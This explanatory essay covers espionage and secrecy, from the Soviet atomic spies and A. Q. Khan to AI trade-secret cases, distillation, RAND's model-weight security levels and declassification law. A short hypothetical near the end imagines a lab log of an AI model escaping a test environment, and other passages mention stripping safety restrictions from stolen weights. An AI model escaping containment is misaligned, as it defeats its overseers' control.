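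Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him. Prosecutors never charged him, because using the Soviet cables decrypted by the Venona project would have revealed in court that the United States could read them. The public learned what he had done when the government declassified the cables in 1995. Keeping Venona secret was less valuable than the government supposed, since Soviet agents had already warned Moscow about the codebreaking.

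### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway reported that, by the best estimates, it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, so spying saved two or three years. He emphasised that Soviet physicists could use the stolen material because they were already good enough to have built a bomb without it.

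Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubted that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists worked so hard to check the stolen data. But he agreed that the spies "saved much uncertainty". Holloway's figure is an informed judgment, since nobody can observe how long the Soviet program would have taken without Fuchs. Still, checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so a saving of a year or more seems likely.

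The spies also helped the Soviet Union work around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the Western allies had tried to buy up worldwide. The poorer ore left to the Soviets would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough to produce plutonium, and the spies had supplied a working design for a plutonium bomb. Even a small gain in time may have mattered, since Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

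### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the most important nuclear spy after the war, worked for a private contractor. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm was a subcontractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. They can also produce uranium for bombs, so the three governments classified the designs.

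In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's Dutch site translating German reports on an advanced centrifuge. After India tested a nuclear device that May, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions of Khan, and the firm eventually moved Khan away from sensitive work. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts.

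A Dutch court convicted Abdul Qadeer Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because the summons had not been properly served. Pakistan made him a national hero. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan was motivated by nationalism and started spying on his own initiative. His case also shows the weakness of relying on a contractor to enforce state secrecy. The designs were classified, but they passed through an ordinary workplace where Khan was useful as a translator and his colleagues trusted him.

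### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). He took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

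While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He had an intern scan his badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at work while he was in China. Google uncovered the scheme in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads, when it learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in China.

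Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage for the benefit of the Chinese government. His lawyer argued that Google had not kept the documents secret because thousands of employees could open them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he uploaded the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023. Planning to get rich in China does not amount to economic espionage, even if the Chinese state might eventually benefit.

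On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that too low for the offence, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

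Unless the appeal succeeds, prosecutors have proved that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he did it for China. They have not charged the Chinese government or any of its officials in the case.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9. An indictment on October 27 charged him with intercepting oral communications, but not with trade secret theft or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison.

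Prosecutors say Alfozan installed the recorder on September 28 after using an AI chatbot, through his wife's account, to research how to build it. They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he was working towards American citizenship and had an interview scheduled for November.

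In October prosecutors wrote that the engineer might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. In mid-November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

On November 23, prosecutors described hundreds of audio files on the former OpenAI engineer's computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". Some recordings also appeared to be on Dropbox, an online storage service, and prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) also reports that he denied stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

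The next day Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that Tse did not regard the case, as it then stood, as one about spying. A prosecutor told Tse that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. That alone would not prove theft, since an engineer might have such material for his job. Alfozan's trial is set for January 20, 2027, though his lawyers want a later date.

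Nobody has charged Saudi Arabia or formally named it as the sponsor. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, but a government might do that for any citizen arrested abroad. Prosecutors make such accusations when they think they can prove them. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform.

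OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed its model weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in a meeting room can capture research plans and training methods that nobody has written down.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a company's model without infiltrating the company. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. For instance, it might collect worked solutions to 100,000 mathematics problems. Its model could then learn to solve such problems in much the same way, although nobody at the rival had seen the original weights. The imitation may be worse at tasks that the questions did not cover.

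An AI company earns money by selling its model's answers, so it cannot withhold them from every customer who might train another model on them. Nuclear weapons programs have no real counterpart to this problem. Scientists could learn something about a foreign bomb by analysing the debris from a test, but no government sold the public access to its warheads.

Distillation is also harder to classify as theft. A customer who breaks the terms of use has probably broken a contract. But the company chose to sell the model's answers, and the customer could argue that training on them is lawful reverse engineering.

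On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The agencies said the companies sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorized access, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. According to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies thought this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that the government ordered or paid for it.

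China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral method that AI companies use everywhere, said that American developers had also distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the state newspaper Global Times objected that the agencies had published no evidence.

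The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies evaded access rules. The American agencies may have evidence they cannot publish without revealing how they got it, as with Venona. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

### What a thief can do with stolen weights

The Soviet Union had the plutonium bomb's design in June 1945 but could not test a copy until August 1949. It first had to find uranium, build reactors, and extract plutonium from the irradiated fuel. Pakistan had Khan's centrifuge designs by the end of 1975 and still needed years to produce weapons-grade uranium, even with a list of suppliers. Other countries had a chance to slow both programs by restricting materials and equipment, but they did not stop either one.

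Training is the slow and expensive stage of developing an AI model, and the victim of a theft has already completed it. Someone who steals the model's weights needs compatible software and enough chips to hold the model, but running one copy takes far less computing power than training it did. The thief can start using the model almost immediately and may be able to train away its safety restrictions.

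Anyone who stole a model's weights would still need large data centres to serve millions of customers, and the weights do not include instructions for building a better model. They may also be out of date within a year, whereas a bomb design remains dangerous for decades.

Stolen training methods are more like stolen bomb designs, because the thief still has to obtain the chips, data and engineers needed to use them. The same is true of the data-centre plans that Ding took. Export controls on chips therefore offer more protection after a theft of methods or plans than after a theft of weights.

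### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware before delivery. It proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
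|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

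A company aiming for level 3 would keep its weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them and run a program to detect disloyal insiders. Level 4 adds much stricter physical security and tighter control over every machine that handles the weights. For level 5, RAND recommended doing research and training on completely isolated networks. It also called for new hardware that would let people use a model without being able to copy it, and for physical limits on how fast data can leave the building.

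The last measure works because weights take up a lot of space. Suppose a model's file is one terabyte and the only connection out of the building carries one megabyte a second. Copying the file would take nearly 12 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than three years. Such a limit suits a model that a few researchers use internally, but a popular public service has to send out far more data. The limit also does little against distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers.

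Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. Their scale is for the security of model weights, so a company at that level might still lose a training method to someone who remembered it or recorded a meeting about it.

### Where the laboratories stand

A Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV after Alfozan's arrest, is the newest detailed account of the laboratories' security, but it does not rate them on RAND's scale. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had warned its leaders and board for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4, though OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

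In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through those accounts they reached some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. In late October, another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems and read Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic acknowledged only that the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user records.

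Three researchers with a commercial AI model are well within the resources that RAND assigns to a level 3 attacker, so OpenAI's code store probably did not meet the level 3 security standard in July. This does not show how well OpenAI protects its weights, which it says it keeps elsewhere under strict access controls. The company says it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

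Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, thinks competition is the underlying problem. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's most powerful adversaries. Groves also had to weigh speed against security when he needed physicists quickly, but he had no commercial rival that might release a product first.

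## How secrets end

Classified information that a spy has stolen or a newspaper has printed is still legally secret until the government declassifies it. The classification order forbids agencies to keep information classified indefinitely, but a trade secret can last as long as its owner keeps it secret.

### Declassification by date

An official who classifies a radar's detection distance must also decide when it will stop being secret. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows the official to choose a date or an event, such as the radar's retirement from service. If the official can't determine either, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information.

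Under a second rule, a record of permanent historical value loses its classification on December 31 of the 25th year after its creation, even if nobody has reviewed it. Records without such value often never reach the public, because they can stay classified until the agency is due to destroy them.

Agency heads can exempt information from declassification for nine reasons, which include protecting intelligence sources, codes, active war plans, the technology in modern weapons, and anything that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Most exempt records must be declassified after 50 years. The main exceptions are the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, which can stay secret for 75 years. To keep records secret for longer, an agency needs approval from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials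 from several departments. In August, ISOO (2026) issued a new list of the exemptions the panel has approved at 25, 50 and 75 years.

Automatic declassification takes a lot of manual work because agencies read records before the deadline to find what they can exempt. When a record contains several agencies' secrets, the National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, sends it to each of them. An agency that does not decide within a year loses its claim to secrecy.

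President Clinton introduced the 25-year rule in 1995 to release huge numbers of old records quickly. In *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, David found that later orders had pushed back the deadlines and added exemptions, and that the public had received relatively few high-level records.

Records from the year of the September 11 attacks reach the declassification deadline on December 31, 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, wants two sets of documents given priority (*Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025*, 2026). One is a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports on al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan from the three years before the attacks. The other consists of 17 interview transcripts, including those of the President and Vice President. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted both released, and the board blames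 the delay partly on a lack of money and modern technology for declassification.

### Nuclear secrets without a deadline

None of these deadlines applies to Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it stays classified until the Department of Energy decides that publishing it would not pose an undue risk to the country's defence and security. A warhead measurement from 1955 is therefore still secret unless the department has released it. Information on the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the United States stored them, often belongs to a separate category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified, and it has no deadline either.

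Nuclear information can also delay the release of other records. In 1998, after agencies had released some Restricted Data by mistake, Congress required reviewers to check old files page by page unless the files were highly unlikely to contain such data.

### The openness initiative

The Department of Energy can release a great deal of secret information when its leaders want to. On December 7, 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary launched an openness initiative by disclosing 204 previously unannounced U.S. nuclear tests. She also spoke publicly about experiments in which government-funded doctors had injected people with plutonium.

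Doctors working for the Manhattan Project began the injections in 1945 to learn how quickly the body excretes plutonium, so that they could protect the workers who handled it. By 1947 they had injected 18 hospital patients, almost all without their informed consent. A congressional report described the experiment in 1986 but attracted little notice. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, spent years identifying the patients and published several of their names three weeks before O'Leary's announcement.

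Clinton then appointed an advisory committee, and agencies searched their archives for it. In 1995 the committee reported that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, many of them with harmless trace amounts of radioactive material. It also obtained a 1947 memorandum in which an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify as secret any papers on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The government agreed in 1996 to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over 12 of the people injected.

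The memorandum was almost half a century old by then, and no deadline had forced the government to release it. A persistent reporter and a sympathetic Secretary, O'Leary, achieved more than the ordinary procedures had, but later Secretaries had no duty to continue her policy.

### Asking for a secret

A historian who doesn't want to wait for a document's declassification deadline can request a mandatory declassification review. She must describe the document well enough for staff to find it, and the agency must declassify whatever no longer needs protection. If the agency refuses, she can appeal within the agency and then to the interagency panel. She can go straight to the panel if the agency takes more than a year to answer her request or more than 180 days to answer her appeal.

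The panel often favours the requester. In fiscal year 2024 it released 20 documents in full and 6 in part, and upheld secrecy for 7, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* reports an older tally, in which the panel released more information from 64 percent of the 1,195 documents it had decided on since 1996. People probably appeal when they think an agency has been unreasonable, so the share would presumably be lower for classified documents in general.

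However, the panel decides few cases. Those 33 documents came from 14 appeals, while about 1,200 were waiting. The panel closed another 44 appeals that year without a ruling, because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn them, and it received 34 new ones. At that pace it would need about 20 years to clear the queue, even with no new appeals. In August 2026 it released 38 documents from the files of a former FBI official, as ISOO (2026) announced. The appeal is numbered 2008-026, so the requester had probably been waiting since 2008.

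Michael Thomas, the office's director, changed the panel's procedures the same month. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) explains that more than half of the waiting appeals had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. Under a notice from ISOO (2026), the panel can return such a case to the agency, which then has another year to make a first decision or another 180 days to decide an internal appeal. Agencies must also treat the panel's rulings as precedents, as LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) had recommended.

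Precedents could settle many similar cases at once. But returning late cases gives more time to agencies that have already taken too long, and the notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) offers another route to disclosure by letting anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 1 allows an agency to withhold properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as Restricted Data. If a record's existence is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny it.

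A FOIA requester can sue after one unsuccessful appeal, and the judge may read the documents in private, but judges usually accept an agency's explanation of why release would harm national security. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, suggests that requesters choose mandatory review because it allows a second appeal, to a panel with a good record.

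FOIA requests also face backlogs, though most do not concern classified information. Agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025 and processed about 72,000 fewer, according to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. The Brechner Center's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* reports that the backlog had already grown by a third in fiscal 2024, to 267,056, and that agencies fully granted only 12 percent of requests that year. At 25 large agencies, backlogs rose by another 27 percent in fiscal 2025 while the number of full-time FOIA staff fell by 16 percent, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

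The Energy Department has tried to shorten its queue of requests by asking people who filed before October 2024 to confirm by email that they are still interested, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). This may remove abandoned requests, but it also burdens people the department has kept waiting.

### Why trade secrets can last forever

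A paint formula can remain a trade secret for a century if no rival works it out. The law sets no expiry date because, unlike a patent, a trade secret does not block independent inventors. Historians have no legal right to see the paint company's records, and the company can usually destroy them once tax, safety and other rules no longer require it to keep them, unless it expects a lawsuit.

Lawsuits sometimes make large numbers of company files public. In 1998 American cigarette makers settled claims by Minnesota and then by 46 other states, and had to release millions of internal documents. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps them in an online archive, where researchers can read what the companies knew about the dangers of smoking. Most lawsuits reveal far less, because the parties settle or a judge restricts who may read the documents.

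Regulators can also demand a company's records and occasionally publish them. After Enron collapsed, the federal energy regulator released hundreds of thousands of emails from the company's employees. Bankruptcy alone usually reveals less, because the court can keep trade secrets out of the public file and whoever buys the company's assets can keep protecting those secrets. A rival that rediscovers a secret can end it more completely by publishing it, but may instead keep it as a trade secret of its own.

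### Company secrets in government files

Information that a company gives to a federal agency does not necessarily become public. FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, when companies were required to submit commercial information, courts generally let agencies withhold it only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect.

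In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each food store in the country received in food stamps. After a trial, a judge found that disclosure would not cause the stores substantial competitive harm and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so a grocery trade association took over the case. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information does not require substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private.

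The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential". Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, wanted agencies to show genuine harm to the owner's business. He argued that a company's habit of keeping something private was not enough, because FOIA exists to give people information they could not otherwise obtain. Congress had told agencies in 2016 to withhold information only if they reasonably foresee harm, but judges disagree about how this applies to Exemption 4.

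If a frontier laboratory gave a federal agency its test results on an unreleased model in return for a promise of confidentiality, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act would probably let the agency withhold them. An official who published them without authority could be prosecuted under the federal Trade Secrets Act.

### A ten-year limit for chemical secrets

Chemical companies must give the Environmental Protection Agency information about their products, and they can claim much of it as confidential business information. Such claims used to last indefinitely. Since June 2016, a company has had to justify most claims when it makes them, and these claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The first claims under this rule reached the ten-year limit in June 2026.

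Companies can renew a claim any number of times, and the limit does not apply to some categories, such as customer names and details of manufacturing processes, so a valuable secret can last forever. The deadline mainly ends claims that companies no longer consider worth renewing. The law also gives health and safety studies little protection, and it lets the EPA disclose even a valid secret when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

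### What AI companies may redact

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them redact trade secrets. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act has no procedure for the public to challenge a redaction.

Hattingh criticised similar provisions in September 2025, when California, New York, Michigan and Illinois were considering bills. A company could lawfully redact an entire testing method, even if nobody could judge the danger without it. It could also redact embarrassing details that only arguably qualified as trade secrets. The Michigan and Illinois bills required outside auditors, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the company would have the interest or expertise to dispute its redactions.

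He proposed a public-interest override that would bar a company from redacting a trade secret if people needed to know it to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk. The company could still remove information for security reasons. He also wanted companies to send their redactions, with reasons, to the state Attorney General, who could contest them after hearing the company's side. Kilic had also called for public-interest exceptions, arguing that patents and copyrights have limits that trade secrets lack.

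Companies have good reasons to resist publication. A testing method may be expensive to develop, and Hattingh accepts that a rival might be able to copy one from its basic premise alone. If the Attorney General made a mistake, nobody could make the method secret again. Companies might also invest less in new tests if they expected to lose control of them.

Companies can also challenge forced disclosure on constitutional grounds, because American law treats trade secrets as property and the government must pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing pesticide data the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not for data submitted after the law stopped guaranteeing secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of cigarette ingredients,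 although the state had never explicitly promised to keep them secret.

Hattingh concludes that states should create the override early, before AI companies can claim that they have come to rely on secrecy. The companies have a much weaker case against a confidential check by the Attorney General, since rivals would learn nothing from it unless the documents leaked.

### A missile fire and an AI incident

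On June 7, 1960, a nuclear-armed BOMARC missile burned at an Air Force base in New Jersey and contaminated the site with plutonium. At first, only people with a clearance and a need to know could have read a classified report on the fire. Once FOIA took effect in 1967, anyone could request it. After Congress strengthened the law in 1974, a judge could review whether it was properly classified. The 25-year rule, after several postponements, would have released most of the text at the end of 2006 unless the Air Force claimed an exemption. Any Restricted Data about the warhead would still have no release date. A historian could request a review of the passages still withheld today, but she might wait more than a decade for the panel's decision.

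Suppose an AI company keeps a log in 2026 of how one of its models escaped from a test environment. A historian has no right to see it, now or later. If the escape counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53, the company must report it to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. But the report need not include the log, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about such incidents.

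A congressional committee could subpoena the log, and someone harmed by the model could demand it in a lawsuit, though a judge might forbid that person to share it. The company could also publish the log at any time without official permission. If it doesn't, it may have deleted the log by the time the historian looks for it in 2051.

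## The costs of too much secrecy

Declassification queues would be shorter if officials classified less. Officials have admitted for decades that the government keeps too much secret, but nobody has measured how much. The harms include repeated work, hidden dangers and bad decisions, and they mostly affect people who didn't choose the secrecy.

### Why officials classify too much

Suppose a technician writes a report on how a new radar performs in snow, and the classification guide is unclear about weather tests. If he leaves the report unmarked and an enemy learns something from it, he could lose his clearance and his job. If he needlessly marks it Secret, engineers at another base may spend a month repeating his tests, but nobody will blame him. Marking the report is therefore safer for him even if he thinks the risk of harm is tiny. The classification order lets agencies punish needless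 classification as well as disclosure, but they rarely punish needless classification.

Congress set up a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to study government secrecy. Its *Rethinking Classification* reported in March 1997 that about 94 percent of classification decisions came from people applying guides or copying earlier markings. An estimated three million people could mark information this way, most with little or no formal training. Few had to identify themselves on the documents, so they had little reason to ask whether secrecy was justified. Since 2009 they have had to identify themselves and take regular training, but their incentives are much the same.

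Secrecy also helps officials who want to avoid criticism. Some officials told the commission that they had classified information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect unclassified material. In other cases the motive is unclear. According to Time magazine, the Army once classified a modern bow and arrow, and the Navy stamped "secret" on a report about shark attacks that happened in 1916.

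The commission thought that needless secrecy endangered the real secrets, because people who see trivial documents marked Secret stop taking the marking seriously. It proposed a law, which Congress never passed, that would have required officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure and ended secrecy after ten years unless the agency justified it again. A reply to Moynihan in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology) pointed out that the executive branch had begun most of the recent reductions in secrecy, including O'Leary's at the Department of Energy. Determined leaders can evidently overcome the incentives for secrecy, but their successors can reverse the policy. Presidents had issued six classification orders since 1951, some of which undid the one before.

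### Estimates, counts and costs

Officials' estimates of how much classified information is needlessly classified range from about half to nine-tenths. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, told Congress in 2004 that the share could be as much as 50 percent. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, a White House national security official under President Reagan, said only about 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets.

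These estimates differ partly because the three were judging different things. Kean had mostly read files about terrorism, while Haave was talking about the whole system. Estimates also depend on whether one counts documents or facts, since a document may contain one real secret among forty harmless paragraphs. Some critics include information that an agency classified at too high a level or for too long, while others include only information that never needed protection. None of the three estimates came from a random sample reviewed by independent experts.

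Challenges by insiders give a much lower figure. Government employees disputed hundreds of classifications in fiscal 2017, and agencies overturned 8 percent of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). But most challenges came from a few agencies, and people are more likely to challenge some markings than others, so the 8 percent doesn't represent the whole system either.

Congress tried to get better evidence through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. It required inspectors general to check at least twice by 2016 whether their agencies followed the classification rules, and it encouraged agencies to consider how carefully staff classified information when giving awards. The inspectors general found many marking errors, but they did not produce a government-wide estimate of how often information was classified needlessly.

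The Information Security Oversight Office last published a full count for fiscal 2017, when officials made about 58,500 original classification decisions and roughly 50 million derivative ones. Such counts are a poor guide to trends. POGO, a watchdog group, reported a rise from nearly 6 million in 1996 to a peak of 95 million, largely because agencies had started to include electronic records. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison 2004) cited an official total of about 33 million for 2001, yet Aftergood (2006) called 15.6 million in 2004, less than half that, a record. Assuming ten pages per decision, Galison calculated that the government had classified about 330 million pages in a year, while Harvard's libraries had added about 60 million. His estimate depends on the 2001 count, so if that count was double the true number, the estimate was also double.

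Official estimates of the cost of secrecy rose from about $5.6 billion for 1995, the figure in the Moynihan Commission's *Overview*, to more than $18 billion for 2017. The earlier figure left out the CIA, so the real increase was probably smaller. Neither total included the cost of repeated research or poor decisions.

The Information Security Oversight Office said in its fiscal 2018 report that reforming its data collection would take several years. It now relies more on inspections. In fiscal 2024 its staff read nine classification guides and found faults in eight, including three that gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgment. The office still collects some cost data but has little confidence in them. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could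 not tell whether the agencies had changed their spending or their accounting.

Reform has been slow. White House staff began to overhaul the classification rules in 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress* lists overclassification as a focus of the board's 2025 meetings. The changes of August 2026 concerned appeals over information already classified, not the initial decision to classify it.

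### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Need-to-know rules keep people ignorant, which can put them in danger. During the Second World War, factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. Most of the workers did not know what they were handling. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much at once.

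The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw workers moving large containers of uranium dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235 atoms. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but in water less than one kilogram can be enough. The solution could release enough radiation to kill people nearby, though it would not explode like a bomb.

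Los Alamos sent another physicist, Richard Feynman, to explain the danger. By his account, the Army did not want the plant's staff to learn the physics, and Oppenheimer told him to reply that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they did. The Army gave way, and the engineers redesigned the plant to keep dangerous quantities apart.

Feynman told the story three decades later and may have embellished it, but the danger was real. In 1958, uranium solution collected by mistake in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. Staff knew about the risk by then, so knowledge alone does not prevent accidents. The Army could have required containers to be spaced apart without explaining why, but people who don't know the reason for a rule may not notice when a new procedure makes it inadequate.

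Secrecy can also hide design mistakes. Quist argues in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that classified research contains more errors because few people can review it, and perhaps none of them is an expert in the field. Galison cites the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, on which the government spent $2.7 billion before giving up. Open programs waste money too, so a few expensive failures cannot show how much of the waste was due to secrecy.

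### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new Bison bombers over an air show, apparently sending some of them round twice to make the fleet look larger. American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of heavy bombers, and in 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force over $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than the analysts had feared.

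After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, President Eisenhower's critics warned that the Soviets would soon be far ahead in long-range missiles. U-2 photographs showed no sign of a large missile force, but Eisenhower kept them secret. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and beat Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president, by about 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote. By September 1961, satellite photographs had persuaded American analysts that the Soviet Union had at most about 25 long-range missile launchers.

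Quist thinks classification may have affected the 1960 election. The Soviet Union had tracked U-2 flights on radar and protested about them since 1956, so the secrecy mainly kept American voters uninformed. However, the U-2 photographs covered only part of the Soviet Union, and US intelligence agencies still disagreed about Soviet missiles in 1960. Publishing the photographs would have weakened Kennedy's claim of a missile gap but probably would not have settled the argument.

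### How long technical secrets last

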